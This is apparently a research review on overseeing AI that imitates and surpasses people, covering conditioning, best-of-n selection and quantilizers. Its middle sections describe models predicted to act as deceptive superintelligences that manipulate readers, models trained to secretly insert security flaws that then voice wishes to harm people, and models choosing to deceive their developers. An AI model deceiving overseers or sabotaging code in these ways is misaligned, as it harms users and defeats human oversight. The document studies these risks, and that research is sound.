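Models do make errors when they combine the parts of an answer. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested models on two-hop questions in several languages and found that, in up to 18% of cases, they answered both parts correctly but the whole question wrongly. A panel that checked only the parts would pass all of those answers.

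Specialists can still provide useful evidence without understanding the whole problem. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds on this observation. Each possible answer to a multiple-choice question belongs to one specialist's field, and a program asks a randomly chosen specialist only whether the correct answer lies in that field. If the specialist says no, that option is rejected. With four options, a model's wrong answer matches the rejected one a third of the time on average, so a model that chooses the rejected option 5% of the time is wrong about 15% of the time.

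This takes more work than ordinary marking. For a model that is 85% accurate, the researchers would need about 3.4 times as many rejections as full answers to get an equally precise estimate. Yin and colleagues also simulated their specialists from existing answer keys. The larger limitation for joined answers is that every option must fall within some specialist's field, and a mistaken assumption about how fertiliser and irrigation interact might not. An overseer deciding whether to act on a particular answer would also need more than the method's estimate of how often a model is right.

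Letting the specialists exchange views should help where their contributions meet. One established way is the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgments separately, see a summary of the group's views and then revise their own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such methods are likely to be insufficient for research tasks that are hard to supervise, because human judgment is limited.

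Mathematics offers an encouraging real case. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed a suitably scaled square grid was close to the best arrangement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this belief using algebraic number theory, a distant field. OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. It is not a pure imitation model, so the case is evidence about checking pooled knowledge, regardless of how that knowledge was produced.

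Nine mathematicians examined the result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Bloom explains that to find it, a person would have needed an unlikely combination of serious time spent on the problem, a willingness to try to disprove what Erdős believed, a belief that less familiar number systems were worth exploring, and knowledge of a specialised part of number theory. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, writes that he lacks the number theory to assess the proof in detail. Daniel Litt, who knows that theory, soon convinced himself that the proof was correct but left others to judge its importance for geometry. Together, the nine could judge much more of the result than most of them could alone.

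But the group had an advantage over the chemist and the engineer, because a proof has to state how its parts fit together. A number theorist could therefore check those connections as well as the parts. The proof was also short, and Victor Wang thinks that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. In this case, the mathematicians seem to have understood the proof as well as checked it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Will Sawin soon found a better solution with the same approach, and that he, Bloom and colleagues used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems.

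### When nobody holds the missing piece

Cunningham lists five ways imitation can surpass people: noise reduction, specialisation, interpolation, tacit knowledge and better priors. The first three correspond to denoising, selecting skills and joining knowledge. The last two do not depend on finding the right specialists.

Someone with tacit knowledge of advertising may recognise a persuasive advertisement but be unable to write one or explain what makes it work. A model that has learned to predict such judgments can search for the advertisement that people would rate highest. Cunningham cites a model trained on human ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may not have been aiming at the same standard. People can still judge a result like this by looking at it, but they can't give a reason that anyone else could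 check.

People can judge even less of a model's output when the model has better priors than they do. A learner's priors are the assumptions it uses to fill gaps in its data, and a model with better ones could find a pattern in human records that no person has noticed. Cunningham illustrates this with two prompts about Venus. A person would answer "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?" from the accepted theory, so an imitation model should do the same. "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" is the start of an observation, so the best continuation is what an observer would have recorded. A model with better priors might predict that more accurately than the theory does.

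Asking the same model about the pattern directly would not reveal it, because the model would give a scientist's answer, that no such pattern is known. The example also requires real observations in the training data. Many published planetary positions come from almanacs, which calculate them from the accepted theory, so in practice both prompts might return the same answer. Cunningham said in 2023 that he knew of no clear case of a language model beating people through better priors, though he notes that simple statistical formulas outperformed experts at some clinical judgments as early as the 1950s.

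Experiments with simulated planets show that accurate predictions can come without an explanation. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network trained on orbits, not on human text. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when the researchers tested how it extrapolated, they found little sign of Newton's mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a network shown a long stretch of the orbit learned a model like Kepler's, which describes the shape of the path, while one shown only the last two positions learned a model like Newton's, which describes the forces. In both studies the researchers already knew which laws to look for, which they wouldn't if the pattern were new to science.

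A panel can't help here, because no member has the missing piece. The overseer has to compare predictions with what happens, which is easy for Venus but slow or dangerous for a new medicine. The overseer also can't tell from a good record which of the next predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models and human experts to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models got 14–26% right and the experts about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however confident they were.

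## Conditioning: asking an imitation model for better work than people produce

Conditioning changes the situation in which an imitation model makes its predictions, while denoising and pooling expertise make better use of what it predicts in a given situation. A model trained on many school essays will predict better writing after a heading that announces a prize-winner, because the essays under such headings in its training text were better. How human the result is depends on what kind of author the model predicts would write something that good.

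### Prompts, labels and target scores

The simplest way to condition a language model is to write a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a heading that promised a full solution to the AI alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model continued with an article explaining that no single solution existed, which is what a real article under that heading would probably have said. When they instead presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote the opening of a report that claimed to contain a solution. The second document was more ambitious but not necessarily more accurate, because a prompt can specify only what someone could observe about a text, such as its title or publisher, and not whether the solution in it works.

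Developers can also attach a quality label to every training example. To train Allie, a chess model that played online against people, Zhang and colleagues put both players' ratings in front of each game. They represented each rating as a blend of two learned markers, one for 500 and one for 3000, so a rating of 1750 was an equal mix of the two. Labels let a model learn from poor work without imitating it later because, as *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) points out, a mediocre action is a perfect example of how a mediocre player acts.

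A label may change how a model uses information more than which information it represents. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the internal state of Maia-2. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly varied between novice and expert settings. So a model set to play like a novice may still represent most of what an expert would notice.

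A target score is a more exact kind of label. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained networks on records of computer agents playing games and controlling simulated robots. Before each action, the record gave the total score the agent earned from that point on. To use a trained network, they entered the score they wanted, let the network predict an action, reduced the target by any points the action earned, and repeated.

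In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. The training data was 10,000 records of random behaviour, which succeeds about 3% of the time. Plain imitation succeeded 1.6% of the time, and the network given a target score succeeded 94.6% of the time. A network that imitated only the successful records reached 95.1%, so conditioning worked about as well as imitating the best examples. Conditioning can occasionally do better than the best examples. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network could beat the highest score in its data when given a target above that score. But according to *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), models of this kind often make too little use of the target, so their behaviour matches it poorly.

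Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what conditioning does when a model carries it out exactly. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

new probability of an action = old probability × (success rate after that action ÷ overall success rate)

Russo proves that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. When it fails, it changes almost nothing. For example, if a player chooses equally often between two moves that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

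The formula also limits how far conditioning can move a model from the people it imitates. No action succeeds more than 100% of the time, so if half of all attempts succeed, conditioning can at most double an action's probability. If one attempt in a million succeeds, an action can become up to a million times as likely. (Sampling until something succeeds obeys the same limit, while keeping the best of n outputs has a formula of its own.)

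Conditioning on a very high target can also favour luck. Russo imagines 99 slot machines that pay erratically, averaging 0.5, and one that reliably pays about 0.9. Conditioning on a moderately high payout favours the reliable machine, but conditioning on a payout near the maximum favours the erratic ones, because they sometimes reach it and the reliable one almost never does.

### Who would have written this?

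Hubinger and colleagues describe conditioning as backward inference. Given a prompt, a good predictor infers which states of the world would most plausibly have produced that text, then predicts what else those states would produce. The inferred state includes the author, so the same request can lead to a human author in one decade and a machine in another. For example, an exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by great human players if it dates from 1990, and by a computer if it dates from 2022.

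They also had GPT-3.5 complete the words "This article was written by" after a bland article it had written on the future of AI, and it completed them with "an AI writer". When they put the same words at the start instead, it named someone called Sophia. The model's own prose may have led it to predict an AI author, although its additional training as an assistant could also have made it more likely to mention AI.

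Bayes' rule shows how quickly such an inference can shift:

odds that the author is an AI = (share of text by AI ÷ share by people) × (how often AI text is this good ÷ how often human text is)

Suppose AI systems write 1% of all text, and that one person in 1,000 and one AI in 10 reach the requested quality. The odds that an AI wrote a given text start at 1 to 99. AI text is 100 times as likely to be good enough, so among texts that are good enough, the odds are 100 to 99, and the author is an AI about half the time. Now suppose only one person in a million and one AI in 20 could meet a harder request. AI text is then 50,000 times as likely to be good enough, and the author is an AI 99.8% of the time. The AI share rises because the harder request halves the AI's chance of success but cuts the human chance a thousandfold.

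Hubinger and colleagues worry most about which AI the model would then predict. If someone asks for a complete solution to alignment dated one year from now, people are very unlikely to have found it by then. The model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive superintelligence having written a convincing document to manipulate its readers. This could happen even if the training text contains no such system, as long as the model assigns some probability to one existing.

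Cohen and Hutter's answer to the story about a superintelligent machine applies here too, since an imitation model can't write a plan beyond its own ability. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the prediction would be inexact, but they don't find this reassuring. They compare the model to a human researcher trying to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. The researcher is only as clever as a person, but nobody should take the researcher's advice, and hundreds of such researchers could be a serious danger. The comparison seems right about manipulation, which people manage without superhuman ability, but it is less persuasive about technical schemes that no person could devise.

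### How far a request can go

A developer might try to rule out AI authors by describing a world without them, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories. Hubinger and colleagues explain that this works only up to a point, because a powerful enough AI could fake the evidence of any such disaster. No description can therefore make the probability of an AI author lower than the probability that such an AI already exists.

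Suppose the model puts that probability at one in 10,000 and predicts that the AI would arrange whatever the prompt describes. If the prompt describes something that would otherwise happen one time in a million, the AI is 100 times as likely as the innocent explanation. Adding reassuring details raises this ratio further if those details are improbable.

Careful conditioning also has an upper limit. Hubinger and colleagues think a careless request becomes unsafe once it asks for more than a typical person would produce. Better prompts might extend the safe range to anything a conceivable person or group could do. Beyond that, no human could have produced the work, so a good predictor has to predict that an AI did. Some work within the limit would still be what Cunningham calls super-strong, because a group working together could have outdone every individual on a question.

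They advise asking a model for no more than it can deliver. If a model can write a good literature review but can't solve alignment, asking it for the solution makes it more likely to imitate an AI author without making the answer any better. They suggest preparing a list of increasingly improbable prompts, testing how much each improves the work, and stopping when the work no longer improves. This requires a way to measure improvement, which is hardest to find for work that overseers can't judge.

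Feeding outputs back into the model makes the problem worse. A year of research that appears overnight is less plausible as human work than the same research appearing over a year, and using it as the starting point for another leap makes human authorship even less plausible. Suppose people would make a given leap one time in 100, while an AI that could make it once could make it every time. If AI systems write 1% of text, the odds that the author is an AI are about even after one leap and about 10,000 to 1 after three in a row. Training on the outputs adds to the effect by putting more text that an AI actually wrote into the data.

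Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to divide a problem into parts and run the model on each part separately, with a fairly ordinary prompt. But more runs give the model more chances to predict a deceptive AI. If each run independently has one chance in 1,000 of doing so, a developer should expect it to happen about once in 1,000 runs.

### Do models infer their sources?

If AI systems wrote nearly all the training texts of a certain quality, a model that accurately predicts such texts will write as those systems do, whether or not it represents authors internally. The assumption that it represents authors matters more when a prompt calls for something better than anything in the data. The model then has to extrapolate, and it will predict what an unseen AI would write only if it extrapolates by inferring what kind of author could have produced the work.

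A chess experiment gives fairly direct evidence that models represent traits of the people they imitate. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network to predict the next character in 16 million human games, without giving it the players' ratings. A simple classifier could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 using the network's internal state, with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

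Karvonen then added the difference between the network's average internal states in high-skill and low-skill games, to push it towards predicting stronger players' moves. In games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate against the weakest level of the engine Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, but in ordinary games it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. This is probably because random moves look like beginners' play, so the network had been predicting beginners' moves when it was capable of better ones.

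*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects evidence of a similar process in language models. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code without being asked, and the models later said in unrelated conversations that they wished to harm people. The same code did not have this effect when the training prompts requested insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that a model learns what sort of character would give the answers it is trained on, and someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is merely following instructions.

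Marks and colleagues also started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. That goal is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and they think it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged it. The model seems to have drawn on what people write about AI.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) asked a model, while it played various characters, whether it had written a given text. When the model was playing the character that had produced the text, it gave an average probability of 78% that it had written it. It recognised each character's text best when playing that character. This makes it more plausible that a model could notice its own outputs when a program feeds them back.

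These findings show that models can track the skill and character of a source. They don't establish that a model asked for better and better work will eventually write as an AI would, which Hubinger and colleagues' argument depends on. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. For instance, one model called a simple sum both wrong and right in a single answer, which few human characters would do. They attribute this to the model's limited ability to portray a consistent character.

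### When AI has written much of the training text

The example with 1% AI text is out of date. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use for training. After correcting for errors in AI-writing detectors, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share had been near zero before 2022 and was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. It was 32.8% on English-only pages, but about 6% on American government and university domains.

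Putting these shares into the earlier example gives the probability that the author is an AI:

| How often people and AI reach the quality | 1% AI text | 6% AI text | 24% AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 1% | 6% | 24% |
| One person in 1,000, one AI in 10 | 50% | 86% | 97% |
| One person in a million, one AI in 20 | 99.8% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The change matters most for moderately ambitious requests, because the extreme request already suggested an AI author when AI text was rare, and ordinary requests still mostly suggest human authors. These are only rough guides to any particular model, because developers filter their data, a page that an AI edited may be mostly human-written, and much AI text comes from little-known sites that may contain few examples of excellent work.

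More AI text also changes which AI a model is likely to predict. In 2023, an AI capable of excellent research was largely hypothetical. Recent training text includes a great deal of writing by real assistants, so a model trained on it is likely to predict an assistant like them when asked for work they could do. If the work is beyond their abilities, the model is still likely to predict an AI whose writing was not in its training data.

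What people write about AI can affect the character of that predicted author. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then described situations to the models and had them choose what an AI assistant would do from one good option and one bad one, such as deceiving its developers. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI, about 1% of the total, raised the rate to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

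The last result also held on questions the added documents didn't cover, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The documents about bad behaviour made no difference on those questions. The models only had to choose between two written options, so the test can't show how they would act in a long and difficult task. But it does show that an inferred AI author needn't be malign, and that developers have some influence over what it is like.

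They have less control over whether the model predicts an AI at all. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns that its data never comes from an AI. If even a little remains, the data no longer supports that conclusion. Visokay and colleagues find that detectors miss some AI text and flag some human writing, so complete removal looks unrealistic for recent web pages. Training only on text from before 2022 would come much closer to excluding all AI text, but it would also exclude everything people have written since.

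### Less trustworthy, or harder to check?

An output isn't harder to check just because the model was predicting an AI author. If a person and an AI would write the same ten-line proof, a mathematician can check it equally well whichever of them the model was predicting. But the overseer loses a reason to trust what can't be checked. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument relies on the fact that people almost never do certain things, which is little evidence of what an AI would do.

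Checking becomes harder when the requested work is itself beyond people, or when the predicted author wants to mislead. In the first case, the difficulty comes from the request and would remain if an unusually gifted person had written the answer. In the second, the overseer faces the kind of adversary in Kirchner and colleagues' soundness condition, so the author's identity does affect how hard the output is to check, even if it is short and clearly written.

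Hubinger and colleagues consider accepting only machine-checkable proofs as outputs, but doubt that this would help much, because few useful outputs take that form and any checking system may have weaknesses. For most of their analysis, they assume that merely reading what a model predicts a malign superintelligence would write is always fatal. That assumption is cautious for planning, but it poorly describes a model with roughly human ability, because people could often recognise its attempts at manipulation.

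Marks and colleagues are more optimistic about recognising the danger. They expect that if a model builds its AI characters from human writing, its dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. An overseer would then know what kinds of misconduct to look for, but that knowledge wouldn't show which particular outputs are deceptive. They are unsure whether their account predicts that a model's written reasoning will stay readable, since the model may not generate that reasoning as its character's words.

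### The case for modest requests

None of this is a strong objection to asking for the work of a careful expert. Careful experts have written a great deal, and other experts can judge what they write. If the model imitates them accurately, the prompt leads it to produce work like good human work, much as training on the best examples would.

Suppose 1% of the model's predicted text is AI work and one text in ten meets the request. Exact conditioning then limits AI text to 10% of the results, even if all of it qualifies. If only one text in 1,000 meets the request, the limit gives no protection, because AI text could account for every result. The same is true of the easier request if 24% of the predicted text is AI work. Its results then remain mostly human only if people meet the request about as often as AI does.

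Developers can make a model more likely to imitate a human than an AI by asking for text from a time or place with few AI authors. Hubinger and colleagues suggest marking training documents with their dates and web addresses, so that a prompt can specify both. If the model assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,000 to an AI having written a given text from the specified source, the probability of an AI author is 9% for the request that one person in 1,000 could meet, but still 98% for the request that one person in a million could meet. A date from before capable AI existed should lower both figures, but it also makes an extraordinary achievement harder to explain, so the model might treat the date as false.

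Asking a model to write as an expert also can't give it ability it lacks, and its own style may still be recognizable. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) asked several models to write reviews in the style of particular people. An automatic authorship test accepted 29–36% of the reviews by the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, and 0–3% of those by the others. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) had five models write posts as 43 different characters. A simple classifier using only word choice identified the model 92% of the time and the character 33% of the time.

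Both studies used models that developers had trained further as assistants, so a pure imitation model might do better. They also measured style, which matters less to an overseer than substance. Even if a review doesn't pass as a particular critic's work, it may still be something a competent critic could have written.

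## Selection: how far picking the best output moves away from human behaviour

Selection requires only more attempts at the same request. A mediocre letter-writer who writes a hundred drafts will probably produce a good one, and readers can judge it as they would any other letter. Whether they can judge a model's best letter the same way depends on how many drafts the model wrote, and on whether the selector chose between whole letters or selected each sentence as it was written.

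### Drawing n outputs and keeping one

Best-of-n is the simplest form of selection, and it leaves the model unchanged. A program draws n outputs independently from the base distribution, scores each one, and returns the output with the highest score.

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was before. The program can only return an output that came up at least once in the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance in a single draw. This limit holds however the outputs are scored, even if an enemy designed the selector. It also holds for any group of outputs. If one letter in a thousand contains a threat, then at n = 16 at most 16 in a thousand selected letters will contain one.

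Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two outputs have the same score:

chance of returning an output = (share of draws scoring no higher)^n − (share of draws scoring lower)^n

In words, none of the n draws may beat the output, and at least one of them must be the output itself. If every individual output is very improbable, as whole letters are, an output's rank alone determines how much likelier it becomes:

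| The output beats | Change in probability at n = 16 | Change at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all draws | 0.0005 times | Practically zero |
| 90% of draws | 3.3 times | 0.003 times |
| 99% of draws | 14 times | 37 times |
| All other draws | 16 times | 100 times |

Poor outputs disappear much faster than excellent ones become common. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) shows this by splitting the formula for picking the best of n outputs into two factors. One shrinks exponentially with n for any output that scores below others, while the other never exceeds n. An output just inside the top tenth has a reasonable chance of being picked from 16 draws but almost none from 100. So as n grows, the selected outputs come from a smaller and smaller share of what the model would have produced anyway.

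### The distance moved, and what it hides

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the base distribution is an average. For each output that selection might return, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, then average over the outputs that selection does return. If every winner had become exactly n times likelier, the result would be log n. Most winners are not quite the best output possible, which brings the figure down to

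log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this gives 1.8 at n = 16, 3.6 at n = 100 and 8.2 at n = 10,000. The value grows slowly, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers had often treated as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper bound, and that the true value can be far lower. In their simplest example, two outputs are equally likely and the selector prefers one of them. Selection can at most return the preferred output every time, which doubles its probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula, however, rises without limit as n grows.

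Another of their examples has five possible outputs. The one with the highest score has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. Best-of-n returns the top output with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n, which works out as follows:

| n | Chance of returning the top output | True KL divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
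| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.7 | 8.2 |

Up to about a hundred draws, selection does little except favour the second-best output, which the model already produced a quarter of the time. Someone reading the winners at n = 16 would meet the rare one about once in 625 readings. At n = 10,000 it is the usual result. (The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that its own model of human players considered about this improbable.)

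For most questions put to a language model, the upper bound given by the formula is close to the true value. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, explain that this is because there are so many possible responses, each very improbable. The formula is less accurate for questions with a few obvious answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked a model for the capital of France, the bound was already well above the true value at about 20 draws.

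Gui and colleagues also show that best-of-n gains nearly as much as possible for the distance it moves. The output it selects beats a single ordinary draw with probability n/(n + 1), or 94% at n = 16, and no other method that moves equally far in KL divergence can raise that probability by even one percentage point. But they caution that two ways of adjusting a model can have the same KL divergence and behave very differently. In their experiments, the measured divergence corresponded poorly to features that readers notice, such as the length of a response.

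KL divergence is an even worse guide to legibility. A value of 3.6 could come from better-argued letters or from letters in an unfamiliar code. The limit of n is more useful to an overseer because it applies to each property separately. Picking the best of n outputs can make any property at most n times as common. If one base output in 10,000 is something no competent person would have produced, at most 0.16% of best-of-16 winners will be of that kind. With a modest n and a good imitation model, nearly all the winners should therefore still be recognisable as something a competent person could have produced.

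The same reasoning gives little assurance that people can check the outputs, because hidden errors are much more common than inhuman outputs. If 10% of a model's solutions contain a mistake that the overseer would miss, best-of-16 could return such a solution up to 81% of the time. The actual rate depends on how strongly a flawed score rewards the mistake.

### Choosing at every step

A program can select sentence by sentence instead of waiting for complete outputs. It can draw four versions of the next sentence, keep the best, draw four continuations of that, and so on. Over 40 sentences it generates 160 in all, which takes about as much computation as generating four complete texts of that length. Choosing among four complete texts makes any given text at most four times likelier, but choosing among four options at each of 40 steps can make a text up to 4 to the power 40 times likelier,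 or about a trillion trillion.

The factor is so large because the increases multiply. Suppose people use an odd turn of phrase in 10% of sentences, each time independently, and the selector favours it. An ordinary 40-sentence text contains four on average. The best of four whole texts contains about six, which is still unremarkable. If the program instead picks the best of four candidates for every sentence, each sentence has a 34% chance of containing the phrase, and the text contains about 14. Without selection, the model would produce 14 or more in only about one text in 54,000.

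A program that selects only whole texts would therefore need tens of thousands of draws to match one that chooses among four options for each sentence. For texts twice as long with the same density of odd phrases, it would need hundreds of millions. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves, for a simplified case in which the steps are independent and the total score is the average of their scores, that the number of whole outputs needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with their length, while the number of options per step need not grow. Real text fits neither assumption, but good and bad steps do tend to average out over a long output, so the difference should persist in a weaker form.

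Beirami and colleagues extend their bound to programs that select more than once. The maximum KL divergence is the formula for one selection multiplied by the number of selections. With four options each time, the maximum is 0.64 for one selection and about 25 for 40.

An overseer who reads step by step may not notice anything wrong. The selector picks each sentence from four that the model proposed, so each is likely to look natural, much as each choice does in a denoised output. But denoising keeps returning to what people most often do, whereas a selector can push the same way at every step, towards something people do only occasionally. A reader who compared complete texts would be much more likely to notice that the text as a whole is peculiar.

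The factor of a trillion trillion is an upper bound, and a selector whose preferences varied from one sentence to the next would fall far short of it. Developers can also lower the bound by selecting less often. Choosing among four versions of each ten-sentence section still requires generating 160 sentences, but allows a factor of at most 256.

### Selecting, retraining and selecting again

Drawing many outputs for every question takes a lot of compute, so developers sometimes train the model to produce the kind of output that would have been selected. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed BOND for this purpose. A model trained with BOND draws one output, which resembles the best of several from the original model.

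Developers can then select among the new model's outputs and train again. Taking the best of n outputs, each already the best of n, gives the same result as taking the best of n² from the original model. After m rounds, the result is equivalent to taking the best of nᵐ. Ten rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to picking the best of more than a million outputs, although the program never compares more than four at a time. Sessa and colleagues recommend rounds of best-of-2 because comparing fewer outputs at a time makes training stable. Fourteen such rounds are equivalent to best-of-16,384.

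One test of the idea used a model that summarises news articles. When it was trained to match the best of 4, 8 or 16 outputs from the original model, its score rose and then levelled off. When the model generating the candidate outputs was repeatedly updated during training, the score kept rising, and the trained model kept moving away from the original.

The arithmetic assumes that each retrained model reproduces the winners' probabilities exactly. A real network also generalises from the winners, so it may give noticeable probability to outputs the original would hardly ever have produced, in which case the limit no longer strictly applies. Retraining also hides how much selection has occurred. An overseer who knows that a program draws one answer per question might reasonably expect ordinary human-like work, when the answer is equivalent to one selected from a million of the original model's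 answers.

### Quantilizers: a limit on harm

Selection can multiply an output's probability by at most a known factor, which is useful for safety. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a proposal on this limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. She wanted an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

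Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human trader might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction, q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a pure optimiser limited to actions that have some probability in that distribution.

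A 0.1-quantilizer samples only from the top tenth of actions in the trusted distribution, which makes each of them ten times as likely. If no action's harm is counted as negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is 100 times. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the formal version, including Taylor's proof that no other strategy gives a better guarantee. A strategy that made any action more than ten times as likely would exceed the 10-fold limit if that action carried all the hidden harm.

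This is why a preference for human-like actions is not enough. Carey's blog post *When to use quantilization* considers a system that adds usefulness and human-likeness into one score and picks the highest-scoring action. Such a system tends to settle on a single action, and if that action causes unforeseen harm, the harm occurs every time. A quantilizer spreads its choices over many actions, so it can't concentrate on the worst one.

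Best-of-n gives the same kind of guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. If one base output in a million does serious harm, then at n = 10,000 at most 1% of the returned outputs do. The quantilizer can also draw outputs until one passes the threshold for the top fraction q, which takes 1/q draws on average.

This guarantee is the same whether or not anyone can understand the output. A hospital manager who can't follow a treatment plan could still know that a dangerous one is at most 100 times as likely as it would be from the doctors the model imitates. That is a form of safety that doesn't depend on legibility, but the manager still can't tell whether this particular plan is dangerous.

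People can measure the base rate of harmful outputs only if they can recognise harm when they see it. To be 95% confident that fewer than one output in a million is harmful, an overseer would need to examine about three million and find no harm in any of them. The overseer could instead rely on what is already known about how people behave, as Cohen and Hutter do, but this evidence counts only if the base distribution really is human.

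### What the guarantee assumes

Selection magnifies an imitation model's errors about people, just as it magnifies people's real but rare behaviour. In the bookkeeper example, the model wrongly gives the bookkeeper a one in a thousand chance of wiring the firm's money to a stranger. Best-of-16 could choose the transfer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 63% of the time. Both figures are within the limit, because the limit compares the result with the model, not with the bookkeeper.

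The risk also grows with repeated use. A risk of up to 1% might be acceptable once, but after 100 uses at n = 10,000, the program has drawn a million outputs, and the chance that it has returned at least one harmful output could be as high as 63%. This upper limit depends on the total number of draws over all uses. A thousand uses of best-of-16 involve only 16,000 draws, which keeps the risk below 1.6%.

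Harm can also come from several outputs that are each harmless alone. Forty messages might each reveal one unimportant detail of a security system, and together reveal how to break in. If a selector chooses each message from four, the combination can become up to 4^40 times more likely, just as if the messages were 40 steps of one text. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where a series of choices determines the result.

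Carey adds that the guarantee concerns harm alone, while people often know only how well things turned out overall. Suppose that one human action in 100 has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another one in 100 has a hidden harm of 1,000. These effects cancel on average, so the human record looks harmless. But a 0.01-quantilizer whose ranking favours the harmful actions would choose them every time, losing 1,000 each time. Net results would give people no warning of this, whereas counting only the harm would show an average of 10 per action, which they would know could rise a hundredfold to 1,000. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

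Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted:

- A car had to reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewarded it for being as far to the right as possible.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward.
- A pinball player had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the score ignored the trapping.

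The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human attempts. Systems trained purely for the score exploited it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. In the hopping task, a quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of attempts did much better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applies. Carey suggests that practice may fall short of theory because the system learns from only a sample of human attempts and copies the best of them imperfectly.

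### Whether the gain is worth having

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn doubts that quantilizing adds much to an imitation model, arguing that power and danger increase together. A single draw from a model of good, capable people is about as safe as a good person, and about as unlikely to solve a problem that good people can't solve. Many draws might produce an exceptional biologist on her best day, or a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist.

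Jermyn also objects to the amount of sampling required. Picking the best of 10,000 outputs narrows the possibilities by a factor of 10,000, which is only about 13 halvings, and each further halving doubles the sampling. He expects that developers would usually get more from training a larger model for longer.

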